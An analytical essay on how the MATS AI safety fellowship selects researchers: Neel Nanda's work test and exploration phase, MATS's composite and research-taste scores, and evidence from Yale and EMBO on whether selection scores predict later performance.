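Neel Nanda asks applicants to do some research rather than propose it, then watches the best of them do more for several weeks before choosing his fellows. A proposal describes work that the applicant may turn out to be unable to do. His is the best-documented MATS stream that selects people in this way, but its work is empirical. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 fellows. His applicants can often test an idea on a real model within minutes, which theorists usually can't do, so mentors of theoretical work could use only some of his design.

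### The task and the five weeks after it

In the round that closed in August 2025, applicants chose an interpretability problem, worked on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sent Nanda a write-up. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary. General study beforehand didn't count towards the limit, so people who already knew the field had an advantage. Nanda also accepted earlier interpretability work but held it to a higher standard. He encouraged applicants to use language models, which MATS normally bans in applications.

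MATS cites the task as an example of a stream's work test and says most streams interview applicants in the final stages. Nanda's stream held no interviews when he described it in a comment in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*.

About 32 applicants went on to a paid, five-week online "exploration phase". For the first three weeks they worked part time, studying, going to talks and doing small projects together. They spent the last two weeks full time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda then picked about eight people, based largely on their sprint projects, for 12 weeks of research in Berkeley.

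The next round kept this design, with an announced December deadline, five weeks online in February and March for about 32 people, and a summer research phase for about eight (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS describes only its general process and mentions no separate round for Nanda, so it isn't clear whether he used the design again.

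Nanda admits that his assessments of potential are "still super noisy". A trial phase makes this noise less costly, because the task has to find a group of 32 that contains the best people and doesn't have to pick out the best eight. Suppose 320 people apply, and their scores on the task correlate at 0.6 with their true ability. If both are normally distributed, an applicant who is better than about 98% of the others has a 46% chance of scoring in the top 32, but only a 17% chance of scoring in the top eight. The trial phase gives many more of these applicants a second look, though over half of them still go out at the first stage. (The 320 and the 0.6 are invented.)

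### What a long task can show

Nanda told applicants that he learns something new from an ideal application, in which the applicant states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. He values well-chosen problems, technical skill and scepticism, and he advises people to try the obvious method before a sophisticated one.

*How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (Nanda, 2025) gives beginners more detailed advice. Nanda much prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one, and thinks poorly of people who exaggerate their results. He says that someone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and that after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. An applicant could therefore give up on one problem after six hours and still have time for a second.

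*My Failed AI Safety Research Projects* (2025) describes a small project of this kind. It started from earlier work on how language models add, which had found that a model stores a number partly as a position along a line and partly as a set of angles. Since logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the author looked for the same arrangement with the logarithms of numbers. They found a line that tracked the logarithm, but no angles, and interfering with the line had no significant effect on the model. They concluded that models probably don't multiply in the way they add. The code is labelled as a take-home, and a commenter mentions the author's submission to Nanda's stream, but neither confirms that this project was the submission.

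A model can contain a quantity without using it, so after finding the line, the author interfered with the quantity to test whether the model used it. A less careful person might have written up the line alone as a discovery. Anyone who had read a tutorial could answer a short question about how to do this check. A long task shows whether applicants do it when they already have a result they like.

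The task also shows how applicants choose a problem, though Nanda gives them a lot of help. For a round in early 2025 he published *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited*, a list that included models that reason at length before answering. In his guide, he tells beginners not to worry about research taste yet, because it takes years of slow feedback to develop, and to get a problem from someone else if they need to. An applicant who takes a problem from the list is following this advice, but shows him less of their taste than one who brings a good problem of their own. Applicants who use the list still have to decide which experiment to run first and when to stop.

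The sprint lets Nanda see what people do in ten working days. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (Caples, Nainani and colleagues, 2025) continued a sprint project on tracing which internal features a language model uses for a task. The model had nine billion parameters, which made the project ambitious for people still competing for a place.

Working in pairs makes the results harder to interpret. If Nanda simply took both authors of the four best projects, each person's selection would depend partly on how strong their partner was. The small projects in the first three weeks can help him judge partners separately if people change partners between projects. Working in pairs is also realistic, because fellows do so during the research phase.

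The task lets in people without obvious credentials. In one 2025 cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows started with little experience of interpretability. Nearly all his recent fellows have published at a major machine-learning conference, but they had his supervision, and nobody knows what the people he rejected would have done with it. Of those in the same 2025 cohort who went no further than the sprint, eight to ten wrote papers based on their sprint projects with Nanda's help, and five found other MATS mentors. He probably turns away capable people after the sprint because he has only about eight places.

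### Fourteen people who failed the central screen

When MATS was choosing its summer 2026 cohort, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the central screen, which used the composite score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that nine passed and 14 failed. Eight of the 14 who failed (57%) and five of the nine who passed (56%) made at least one stream's ranked list, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants who reached the streams.

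MATS notes that the eight must have reached the streams by some path other than the composite, possibly Nanda's own process, but doesn't say how many of them he ranked himself. There was at least one other path, since Arthur Conmy, who also mentors in interpretability, planned to interview people from the sprint whom Nanda did not take, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. But Conmy is a former fellow of Nanda's and works for him at Google DeepMind, so his choices would only weakly confirm Nanda's judgment.

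Nanda had put these 14 people among his top 32 or so, but their composite scores were below the bar. MATS's analysis concludes that the composite "correctly identified" them as below the bar, but this only repeats that their scores were low. MATS also accepts that the composite may have missed talent that Nanda's criteria pick up.

The 57% doesn't show that Nanda was right, either. If he did most of the ranking, it largely shows that he still liked people he had already chosen and then taught for five weeks. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 79%. The nearly identical rates for those who passed and failed are also weak evidence that the composite was useless among Nanda's trainees, because groups of nine and 14 could easily fail to show a large difference.

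To settle the disagreement, MATS would need to know how good the fellows' research turned out to be. Mentors had not yet rated that cohort when MATS compiled its overview in May 2026, and their ratings would help only a little here because Nanda would be rating people he had picked. MATS could instead ask outside researchers to judge the final projects without knowing who wrote them or who had passed the screen. MATS would still learn nothing about people with high composites whom Nanda had rejected, unless other mentors took them and the same judges read their projects.

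### Trying out theorists

Nanda suggests that beginners make a new plot every few minutes if their experiments are quick. Someone who makes one every ten minutes for eight hours sees 48 plots, any of which could show that they are wrong. A theorist who spends 12 hours studying when one reasoner should trust another has only their own counterexamples to show them they are wrong. They may end up believing in a bad definition, or having rejected three. A mentor can give credit for the rejected definitions, as Hebbar and Soares did for failed schemes. But the rule about changing approach after two hours would hurt theorists, because they can easily go two hours without learning anything and still be on a good path.

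A longer trial gives theorists more time, and a mentor can point out some of the problems that an experiment would have revealed. MATS planned a trial of this kind for its summer 2022 cohort. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* describes four weeks of reading at about ten hours a week, followed by a two-week research sprint with a mentor "to test fit". Participants would receive $6,000 for completing both and, if all went well, continue to eight weeks of research in Berkeley. The mentors included John Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, so the trial covered conceptual research as well as experiments.

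The sprint was due to end on 15 July. Three days later, four posts appeared that link to the programme's announcement, including a distillation of Hubinger's work and an essay on conditioning generative models for alignment. They probably came from the sprint. If so, people new to conceptual work could write something worth reading in about two weeks. A distillation mainly shows that its author has understood someone else's idea, but the topic of conditioning outlasted the sprint. MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* credits the cohort with a paper on conditioning predictive models, which Treutlein, one of the fellows, wrote with Hubinger and others.

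The wording of the plan suggests that MATS expected most people to continue, whereas Nanda drops about three in four. A sprint that nearly everyone passes can catch serious mismatches between a fellow and a mentor, but it can't do much to separate good applicants from very good ones. Its advantage is smaller groups. With 31 fellows and seven mentors, each mentor had four or five people to argue with on average. Nanda has 32, and a theorist could hardly spend two weeks reading and objecting to that many people's drafts.

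By the winter of 2023-24, MATS had replaced the training phase with discussions of AI strategy in every stream except Nanda's, including the theory streams. Nanda's stream, whose applicants could most easily correct their own mistakes, kept its trial phase.

### Wentworth's teams

That summer's participants worked in teams of three, according to Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022). Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the theorist put ideas into words and wrote up the team's work. Wentworth thought it was hard to find people with even two of these skills. Experimentalists were the easiest to recruit, since experience in machine learning is a decent sign of ability. Good writing was a decent sign of a distillitator. Theorists were the hardest to recognise, especially because most aspiring theorists explain things badly.

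If Wentworth is right, a theory mentor should not copy Nanda's emphasis on the write-up. A theorist with a good idea and a confusing explanation would get much the same mark as someone with no idea. A distillitator could make the explanation clearer, but then the mentor might not know whose idea it was. Wentworth's rules reduce this problem by having the distillitator ask for examples and repeat the idea back, without suggesting solutions or steering the conversation. A mentor who sat in on the session could see whether the distillitator followed these rules.

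In one of Wentworth's exercises, a theorist turns an intuition into a mathematical conjecture with a partner's help. In the example, a host who wants ten people at a party on the same night has to send them all the same time and place. The theorist generalises this to the claim that a system steering part of the world into a small set of states needs actions that "point in the same direction", and tries to state formally what that means. The pair then compare what can vary in the story with what can vary in the mathematics. For example, in the story the host can move the party to Friday by changing all ten invitations, but not by changing only five.

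Suppose the theorist has defined "the same direction" as sending identical messages. That fits the story so far, but it fails if one guest reads only French, because the host must send that guest a different message to get the same result. The theorist has found this flaw within an hour, without an experiment. They are unlikely to find out in a trial of this length whether a better definition would be useful for understanding AI.

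Wentworth designed the exercises for training and did not know whether they taught lasting skills. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, a participant's account, calls them useful but suggests that Wentworth may have valued some of the skills more than other alignment researchers would. A mentor who used the exercises for selection would partly be measuring how quickly applicants adopt that mentor's way of working. That is useful to know, but it could count against applicants who already have a good method of their own.

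Newcomers would also be at a disadvantage. Dovetail estimates that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations, which is longer than Nanda's whole exploration phase, and most of that phase is part time. A mentor with only two weeks could set a question from a field the candidates already know, such as probability or game theory, and ask them to find a definition there. The mentor could also have them change partners after the first week to separate their contributions.

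## MATS's research-taste test of 2026

A mentor can also help newcomers by setting the question in a fictional world that no applicant has read about. Many empirical streams did this when they chose fellows for MATS's summer 2026 cohort. They gave applicants a structured exercise in evaluating a made-up line of research on nanobots (microscopic robots). Nearly 400 people took the same test, so MATS could compare scores with mentors' choices across a larger sample than any single stream could provide.

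### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS (2026) took applications until 18 January and scheduled the later evaluations for late January through March. After removing duplicates, MATS counted 2,203 applicants, of whom 1,991 passed the language model's first screen. For empirical applicants, MATS combined the model's later ratings into the composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

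Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical execution score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so mathematics makes up 7% of the composite. MATS also multiplied the research rating by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in a field adjacent to the streams' work, and by 0.60 if it was in a distant one.

Suppose each rating runs from 0 to 4. A mathematician gets 4 for research in a distant field, 4 for mathematics, 1 for each kind of engineering and 3 for soft skills, which gives a composite of 2.21. An engineer gets 2 for directly relevant research, 1 for mathematics, 4 for each kind of engineering and 3 for soft skills, which gives 2.64. Ranking the engineer higher may be right for experimental work, but a theory mentor would probably want the mathematician.

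Theory mentors followed the composite loosely, if at all. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* correlates the composite with each stream's ranking of applicants. The correlation was −0.52 for the Alignment Research Center, 0 for Murfet and Hoogland, 0.15 for Demski and 0.25 for Ngo. These streams ranked five to 13 people each. The Alignment Research Center ranked six, and with so few people, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.52 occurs by chance about three times in ten.

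MATS chose the weights by judgment. In MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, a model fitted to the streams' choices raised the weight of mathematics from 7% to 23% and cut that of machine-learning engineering from 17.5% to zero. The refitted score had an AUC of 0.710, against 0.674 for the original and 0.675 for a plain average of the five ratings. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so a mentor with several sensible ratings needn't worry much about how to weight them.

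About 600 applicants reached the streams on their composite scores. Others arrived by different routes, including 133 whom MATS added because the language model had recommended them for particular streams, according to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*. These additions probably explain most of the gap between MATS's two counts of empirical applicants at this stage, 638 and 791. The analysis of the research-taste test uses the larger count. Across all tracks, streams ranked 189 people. MATS made offers to 126 of them and waitlisted the other 63.

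### What applicants did

MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives each applicant a score for each of the test's two parts, a final score and a tier. Each stream decided whether to use the test.

An applicant for the next cohort, in autumn 2026, described a research-taste test that took about an hour and a half. It had a fictional scenario connected with AI, and most of the work was coming up with hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to do first. The applicant thought MATS wanted to see whether they could reason well without becoming overconfident or making too much of irrelevant details. This test may have differed from the summer one, because the applicant does not mention nanobots and MATS had considered cutting the summer version to one part before the autumn round. But both had an invented scenario and asked for judgments about research, so the account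 is a reasonable guide to the summer test.

MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. If both parts measure the same thing equally well, the reliability of the whole test is 2 × 0.64 / (1 + 0.64), or 0.78, by a standard formula. That is high for a test of something as vague as taste. However, both parts used the same scenario, and perhaps the same grader, so an applicant who found nanobots easy to think about would have scored higher on both. The reliability would probably be lower with a new scenario and a new grader.

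### How far the scores agreed with mentors

Streams ranked a larger share of applicants in each higher tier. The table leaves out 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools.

| Tier | Applicants | Mean score | Share that streams ranked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% | 35–60% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% | 22–35% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% | 14–30% |
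| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% | 6–24% |

The top and bottom tiers clearly differ, but the two middle tiers may not. For all 393 takers, including the flagged ones, the final score had an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694).

The scores of ranked and unranked applicants overlapped heavily. A quarter of unranked applicants scored above 55.2, while half of ranked applicants scored below about 54. A mentor who considered only the top tier would have missed 74 of the 100 unflagged applicants whom streams ranked. Dropping only the bottom tier would have removed 50 people, including six of those 100. Mentors could therefore use the scores to shorten a long list slightly, but the scores were much too weak to be the only basis for choosing fellows.

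The composite did about as well among the same people, with an AUC of 0.624. MATS calls the two scores "imperfectly correlated", but at 0.03 there was almost no correlation. Most test takers had already passed a screen on the composite, which would have weakened any correlation.

In MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the research-taste score to the composite raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669. This is close to the AUC of about 0.68 expected if both scores are normally distributed and independent within each group. But the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the true gain could be zero. Adding only the first part of the research-taste test gave a similar gain of 0.051, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.104.

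MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* tries a simpler combination, counting how many of an applicant's five scores were above the median. Streams ranked 9% of applicants with no scores above the median and 67% of those with all five above it. The count partly reflects who took the research-taste test, because MATS treated anyone who had not taken it as not being above the median on it. Streams ranked only 11% of these people, compared with 26% of those who took the test. The count's AUC was 0.680, almost the same as the composite's 0.678.

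### Did the scores influence the choices?

All these figures measure agreement with mentors' choices, not research quality. Even the agreement may be misleading, because mentors may have seen the scores and taken them into account when choosing.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite's AUC is 0.82 among all 1,683 empirical applicants but only 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams. MATS had turned away the other 892, mostly because of low composites, so no stream ranked any of them. MATS recognises this and treats 0.68 as the fairer figure.

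It does not apply the same caution to the research-taste test, although mentors probably saw those results too. Streams had opted in to the test, presumably because they wanted to use it. MATS also reports that mentors "looked past the score" when an applicant had misused AI. They could do this only if they knew the score or the flag.

Even a modest use of the scores could account for the AUC. Suppose the test measures nothing and 100 people take it. Mentors discard the 20 lowest scorers and pick 26 of the other 80 at random to rank. On average, each ranked applicant has outscored all 20 discarded applicants and 27 of the 54 other unranked ones. That is 47 out of 74, an AUC of 0.635, which is almost exactly what MATS found for the real test.

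Mentors did not follow this rule, since they ranked six people from the bottom tier and clearly favoured the top tier over the middle. At least one stream took an interest in 76% of the top tier (by inviting them to an interview, for example) and 42% of the bottom tier. The gap persisted after this first cut, when streams ranked 62% of the remaining people from the top tier and 29% of those from the bottom. Either the test measured something that mentors also noticed when they looked more closely, or the scores still influenced them.

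MATS may already have the records to find out which. An applicant could apply both to streams that used the test and to streams that didn't. If mentors in the streams that didn't use it never saw the scores, their rankings would be a fair check, but the published analysis counts a ranking by any stream without separating the two groups. In a later round, MATS could also withhold the scores until mentors have submitted a first ranking.

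MATS checked the composite against one outcome that its own ratings had not shaped. A joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream set a five-hour research-engineering task, and 87 people completed it. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* gives a correlation of 0.05 between their composite scores and their marks on the task, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. These people had all passed several earlier screens, which tends to weaken correlations, and good engineers are not always good researchers. Still, a score can agree with mentors' choices and have little relation to performance on an independent task. The analysis contains no such comparison for the research-taste test.

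The takers were also stronger applicants than the non-takers, with a mean composite of 2.68 compared with 2.25. MATS infers that the AUC would be lower in the whole pool, but this doesn't follow. The AUC compares takers only with each other, and selecting people by composite barely changes the distribution of research-taste scores when the two are almost unrelated. When discussing the engineering task, MATS argues the opposite, that a narrower pool makes correlations look too small. A better reason for caution is that the takers had applied to streams whose mentors wanted this test, and other mentors may care about different qualities.

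### The policy test and the analysis itself

MATS gave a separate writing test to 82 applicants interested in policy and governance. In D4's table, ranked and unranked applicants have the same mean score (3.2) and median score (3.5), although D4's summary describes the ranked applicants' scores as "visibly higher". MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports an AUC of 0.533 for the test, with an interval from 0.378 to 0.685. Streams ranked only 16 of the applicants who took it, so the test could be as good as the research-taste test or worse than chance.

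The prose and the numbers disagree in other places too. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* describes streams working on AI control as weighting mathematics "strongly negative", but the coefficient in its table is +0.15. D1's summary says that applicants with a high composite and few other high scores have a better chance than those with the reverse pattern, but in its table, streams ranked 16.5% of the first group and 18.2% of the second. Readers should therefore rely on the tables and treat the summaries with some suspicion.

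MATS dates the analysis 10 May 2026 but names no author. Whoever wrote it uses "I" and presumably worked for or with MATS, since they had its application records and mentor evaluations from several cohorts and made recommendations for the next round. An AI system probably did some of the work, because the notes on method mention an instruction file of the kind people write for Anthropic's coding assistant. That might also explain a few of the mismatches.

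### An invented setting for theorists

The test was for the empirical streams, so theory mentors can't assume that its AUC would hold in theirs. They could still borrow the idea of an invented setting, because applicants couldn't look up the flaws in a line of nanobot research that MATS had made up. Applicants for Hebbar and Soares's stream, by contrast, could find most of the difficulties of the diamond question in an article.

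A theory mentor would have to make the task more conceptual. Here is one possibility, written as an illustration:

> A committee of clerks has run a set of river gates for 30 years. After every rainstorm, the river returns to 3 metres. Each clerk sees only a gauge and the last entry in a ledger. A researcher concludes that the committee wants the river at 3 metres. What else could explain the records, and what would you find out first?

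The committee might want the gauge to read 3 metres, whatever the river's actual level. Or it might have no goal and follow a fixed routine that happens to work for ordinary rain. The table shows the river level each explanation predicts, assuming the gates can handle any storm.

| Follow-up | Wants the river at 3 m | Wants the gauge at 3 m | Follows a routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read another year of ordinary records | 3 m | 3 m | 3 m |
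| Watch what happens after record rainfall | 3 m | 3 m | Above 3 m |
| Let the gauge slip so that it reads half a metre too high, and tell the clerks | 3 m | 2.5 m | 3 m |

An applicant who asks for more records will learn nothing, however many they read. The other two follow-ups together distinguish all three explanations. The 30 years of service are a distraction, since a committee could keep up any of the three habits for that long. Because the mentor invented the river, they can draw up this table before reading any answers, and two graders who use it should give similar marks. Mentors can't draw up such a table for an open research question, because nobody knows which next step is best.

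Prior reading would still help a little, because an applicant who remembers the diamond maximiser that fools its own camera will think of the gauge quickly. The exercise also doesn't test the hardest part of theoretical work. The mentor could add it by asking for a definition of "wants" under which a committee can want something that none of its clerks wants, but graders would then disagree more.

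Writing a good scenario takes time, and a mentor would need a new one for each round. Theory streams could share the work, as the empirical streams did with the nanobot test. If all 229 theory-track applicants who reached the streams in summer 2026 had taken one test and its AUC had been 0.63, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 0.55 to 0.71. That interval is wide, but it would exclude chance (an AUC of 0.5). No theory mentor could expect to exclude chance with only a few fellows a year. The mentors would have to rank their applicants before they saw the scores.

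## Whether application scores predicted mentors' ratings

Even if theory mentors shared a test and ranked applicants before seeing the scores, they would learn only whether the scores matched their rankings. They would have to follow people after admission to find out whether the test identifies good researchers. MATS has done this for three cohorts, using mentors' ratings of each fellow's domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment" (roughly, commitment to the programme's aims). MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four ratings and compares the result with what MATS knew about the same people when they applied.

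### How much the applications explained

For each cohort, the analysis used applicants' coding scores, their level of education, and counts of the skills they seemed familiar with, practised in or expert in. For the two later cohorts, it added reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation. It then calculated the weighted sum of these features that best matched mentors' ratings. R² is the share of the variance in ratings that this sum accounts for.

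| Cohort | Fellows | R² | R² expected by chance | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 57 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Winter 2025-26 | 55 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The last two columns, which are not from MATS, are based on the assumption that the model had five features in the first cohort and nine in the others. This is the most natural reading of MATS's list.

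In summarising these results, MATS says the scores explained under 25% of the variance, but two of its three figures are higher. It may be referring to their average, which is 0.23, or repeating an earlier analysis of the summer 2025 cohort that found an R² below 0.25. MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* also gives inconsistent numbers of fellows for the same analysis: 37, 58 and 55.

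The raw figures are also too high. The model's weights are fitted to the ratings, so they reflect chance patterns as well as real ones. If each of 57 people were assigned five random numbers, the best weighted sum of those numbers would explain about 9% of the variance in ratings on average. With adjusted R², which corrects for this, the first cohort's scores explain none of the variance, and the third cohort's result could still be due to chance. Only the summer 2025 figure is clearly better than chance.

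A simpler model, which uses only the four reviewers' scores, gives steadier results. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports an R² of 0.16 for this model among 86 fellows from summer 2025 and 0.18 among 59 from the following winter. Both fall to 0.12 after adjustment, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. That is decent for a few scores given before anyone had met the fellow's mentor or chosen a project.

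MATS concluded that a rubric can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork". This may be true, but the analysis doesn't test it, because it covers only people who were admitted, almost none of whom came from the bottom of the applicant pool.

### The coding test

The result was much clearer for the CodeSignal coding test. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that coding scores predicted who got in but not who did well. The table adds approximate confidence intervals for the correlations.

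| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows rated | Correlation with ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 |
| Winter 2025-26 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 |

Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between fellows' coding scores and mentors' ratings was about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05, so better coders did not get noticeably better ratings. The AUCs are less surprising, since reviewers had the coding scores when they made their decisions, and MATS gave a zero to anyone caught cheating.

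MATS called this one of its most robust findings and recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight. But the correlations cover only admitted applicants, while MATS uses the test on applicants before they are admitted.

### Range restriction

When a programme admits only high scorers, their scores lie close together, and a correlation calculated among them will usually be smaller than in the whole pool. Psychologists call this range restriction. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard correction. If r is the correlation among those admitted and k is the number of times more widely scores spread in the whole pool (the ratio of the standard deviations), the correlation in the whole pool is

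R = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²).

With r = 0.2 and k = 2, the estimated correlation among applicants is 0.4 / √1.12, or about 0.38. A test that predicts ratings only weakly among fellows could therefore be a reasonable way to screen applicants.

The formula assumes that the programme selected people on this score alone, that performance rises linearly with the score, and that performance varies equally among people with the same score, whatever that score is. A linear relationship is doubtful for coding. Someone who can't write a working experiment will struggle in an empirical stream, but past a certain level extra speed may not matter.

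The first assumption causes the most trouble. Le and Schmidt (2006) say that programmes rarely select on the score alone and typically select on something else that is correlated with it. MATS did too, since it also considered research experience, references and answers to mentors' questions.

The formula can be far off, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the whole pool, performance correlates at 0.2 with coding scores and at 0.4 with research record, and that coding and research record are unrelated. The programme admits the top tenth on a sum that counts research record twice as heavily as coding. Coding scores then have an AUC of about 0.74 for admission, in the middle of MATS's range. But among those admitted, they correlate with performance at only 0.04, because weak coders got in only if their research records were exceptional. The formula leaves this correlation at 0.04,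 when it should return the whole-pool value of 0.2.

MATS's data show signs of such a trade-off. Fellows with higher coding scores got lower ratings for mission alignment in all three cohorts, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. They also got lower ratings for knowledge of AI safety in the first two. Admitting some weaker coders for their knowledge and commitment would produce this pattern. The test may still be useless, since its correlation with research execution was slightly negative in every cohort. But MATS can't settle the question with fellows' ratings alone, and the evidence doesn't justify dropping the test.

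The five-hour engineering task that mentors at Anthropic and OpenAI set in 2026 has the same problem. If composite scores were spread twice as widely in the whole pool, the formula would raise their correlation with marks on the task from 0.046 to 0.09, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.48. The corrected estimate is still close to zero and is less certain than the original.

When MATS compared applicants in the top and bottom halves on the research engineering task, the mathematics rating, one part of the composite, did worse than chance at telling them apart (AUC 0.337, 95% interval 0.233 to 0.456). Taken literally, stronger mathematicians were worse at research engineering. Selection could also produce this result, if applicants with little engineering experience reached the task only because they were strong in something else, such as mathematics. Either way, the result matters little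 for theory mentors, because few theorists need to pass an engineering task.

### What the ratings measure

The mentors' ratings may not measure research well. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single general factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variance in the four scores, depending on the cohort. If the scores were unrelated, the figure would be not much above 25%. MATS attributes the overlap to a halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect raises their other scores. Some of the overlap could be real, because a fellow who does good research may also learn more about AI safety. The analysis can't separate the two explanations.

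The general factor is a problem for theory mentors whichever explanation is right. A mentor might want to know whether a selection question finds people who can choose good definitions. No rating measures this, and the closest ones, domain skill and research execution, largely rise and fall with the other ratings. Half of the average comes from knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment, and a fellow can have plenty of both without proving anything.

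Most fellows also get similar marks. In the winter of 2025-26, the middle half had averages between 6.75 and 8.25 out of 10, according to MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. A mentor who is a point stricter than the others can therefore move a fellow from the top quarter to the middle. Research on workplaces suggests that such differences are common. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* reanalysed two large sets of performance ratings and found that general performance explained much less of the variance than researchers had believed, and that the type of rater explained much more. MATS averaged the ratings when a fellow had more than one, so it could check how well those raters agreed. If the ratings' reliability were 0.5, the correlation of 0.35 for reviewers' scores would rise to about 0.49 with perfectly reliable ratings.

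MATS also has reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 between these grades and mentors' ratings in successive cohorts. Good fellows may not always write good plans, but if the grades and the ratings were both meant to measure the quality of a fellow's research, at least one of them measures it badly. The grades predicted publications no better, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08.

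Publications don't depend on mentors' impressions, but they take time to appear. By May 2026, only 14% of the winter 2025-26 fellows had published anything since the programme. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting who would publish. The reviewers' score for past publications contributed most where it was available. The AUCs are inflated in the same way as the R² values. The highest comes from 21 people, ten of whom had published, and a model given nine random numbers for each person could easily separate the two groups equally well.

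The timing of a rating matters even more in theoretical research. A mentor who rates a fellow after ten or twelve weeks may be rating a definition that nobody has tried to use yet. Many fellows continue their work afterwards. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for an extension got one, and that they used it to continue their research and turn findings into publications. If a theorist's first definition fails in week nine and the second works in month five, the mentor would give a poor rating to research that later turned out to be good.

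### Yale's interviews

An introductory fellowship at Yale comes closer to meeting the correction formula's assumptions. Yale's effective altruism group interviewed applicants, scored them from 1 to 5 on six criteria and admitted roughly the top 15 each time. McCurdy and Woodside later ranked the fellows in four cohorts by how involved they had become, from those who went on to lead the group down to those who dropped out and never returned. The correlations between interview scores and involvement were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

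Commenters raised the problem of range restriction. One pointed out that height correlates little with pay among professional basketball players, yet teams are right to choose tall ones. McCurdy and Woodside replied that they had interviewed only 22 people for each of the two spring cohorts and admitted most of them. Since they chose people mainly by interview score, the standard correction formula should work reasonably well here, but it doesn't show that higher interview scores predicted higher ratings. In summer 2020, when 40 people had interviews, scores in the whole group would have spread about 1.8 times as widely as among those admitted, and correcting for this changes the correlation from −0.07 to −0.13.

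The samples are tiny, however. The average correlation across all four cohorts is about −0.05, with an interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.2, so the interviews might have had slight value. Following up rejected applicants would not have helped much, because the fellowship itself was supposed to make people more involved. McCurdy and Woodside knew of about three rejected applicants who became involved later, and all three had reapplied and completed the fellowship.

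Yale's group decided to accept everyone above a basic standard and guarantee later places to those there wasn't room for. A theory mentor with three places can't do that. Involvement in a student group is also very different from research ability, so Yale's result is mainly a reason to be cautious about interview scores that nobody has checked.

### EMBO's fellowships

The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) funds postdoctoral researchers, so its results are more relevant here. In *Talent Identification at the limits of Peer Review*, Klaus and del Alamo examined how the careers of the top-ranked applicants from 2007 had progressed by 2017. After a first round had identified the most promising applicants, the reviewers' final choices among them were not substantially better than random. The information in the applications was not sufficiently predictive, so reading them more carefully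 would probably not have solved the problem.

*Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?* (Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin, 2008), an earlier study, seems to contradict this. It followed 668 applicants from 1998, of whom EMBO had approved 130. Approved applicants later published 31% more papers than rejected ones, and their papers received 22% more citations. Some of that advantage may have come from the fellowship, which paid for up to two years of research. But the papers they had published before applying also had 53% more citations each, so the committee partly chose people who were already doing well.

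The two results are consistent because Bornmann and colleagues compared approved applicants with everyone EMBO had rejected, including the weakest, whereas Klaus and del Alamo looked only at strong candidates. Del Álamo, the second study's co-author, writes in *Selecting the best..from the best* (2026) that peer review can tell very good applicants from very bad ones but fails when choosing among the very good. That may be too sweeping. In *Dealing with the limits of peer review* (2021), Bendiscioli and Garfinkel cite a study of funded grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008. Even among these, grants with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents.

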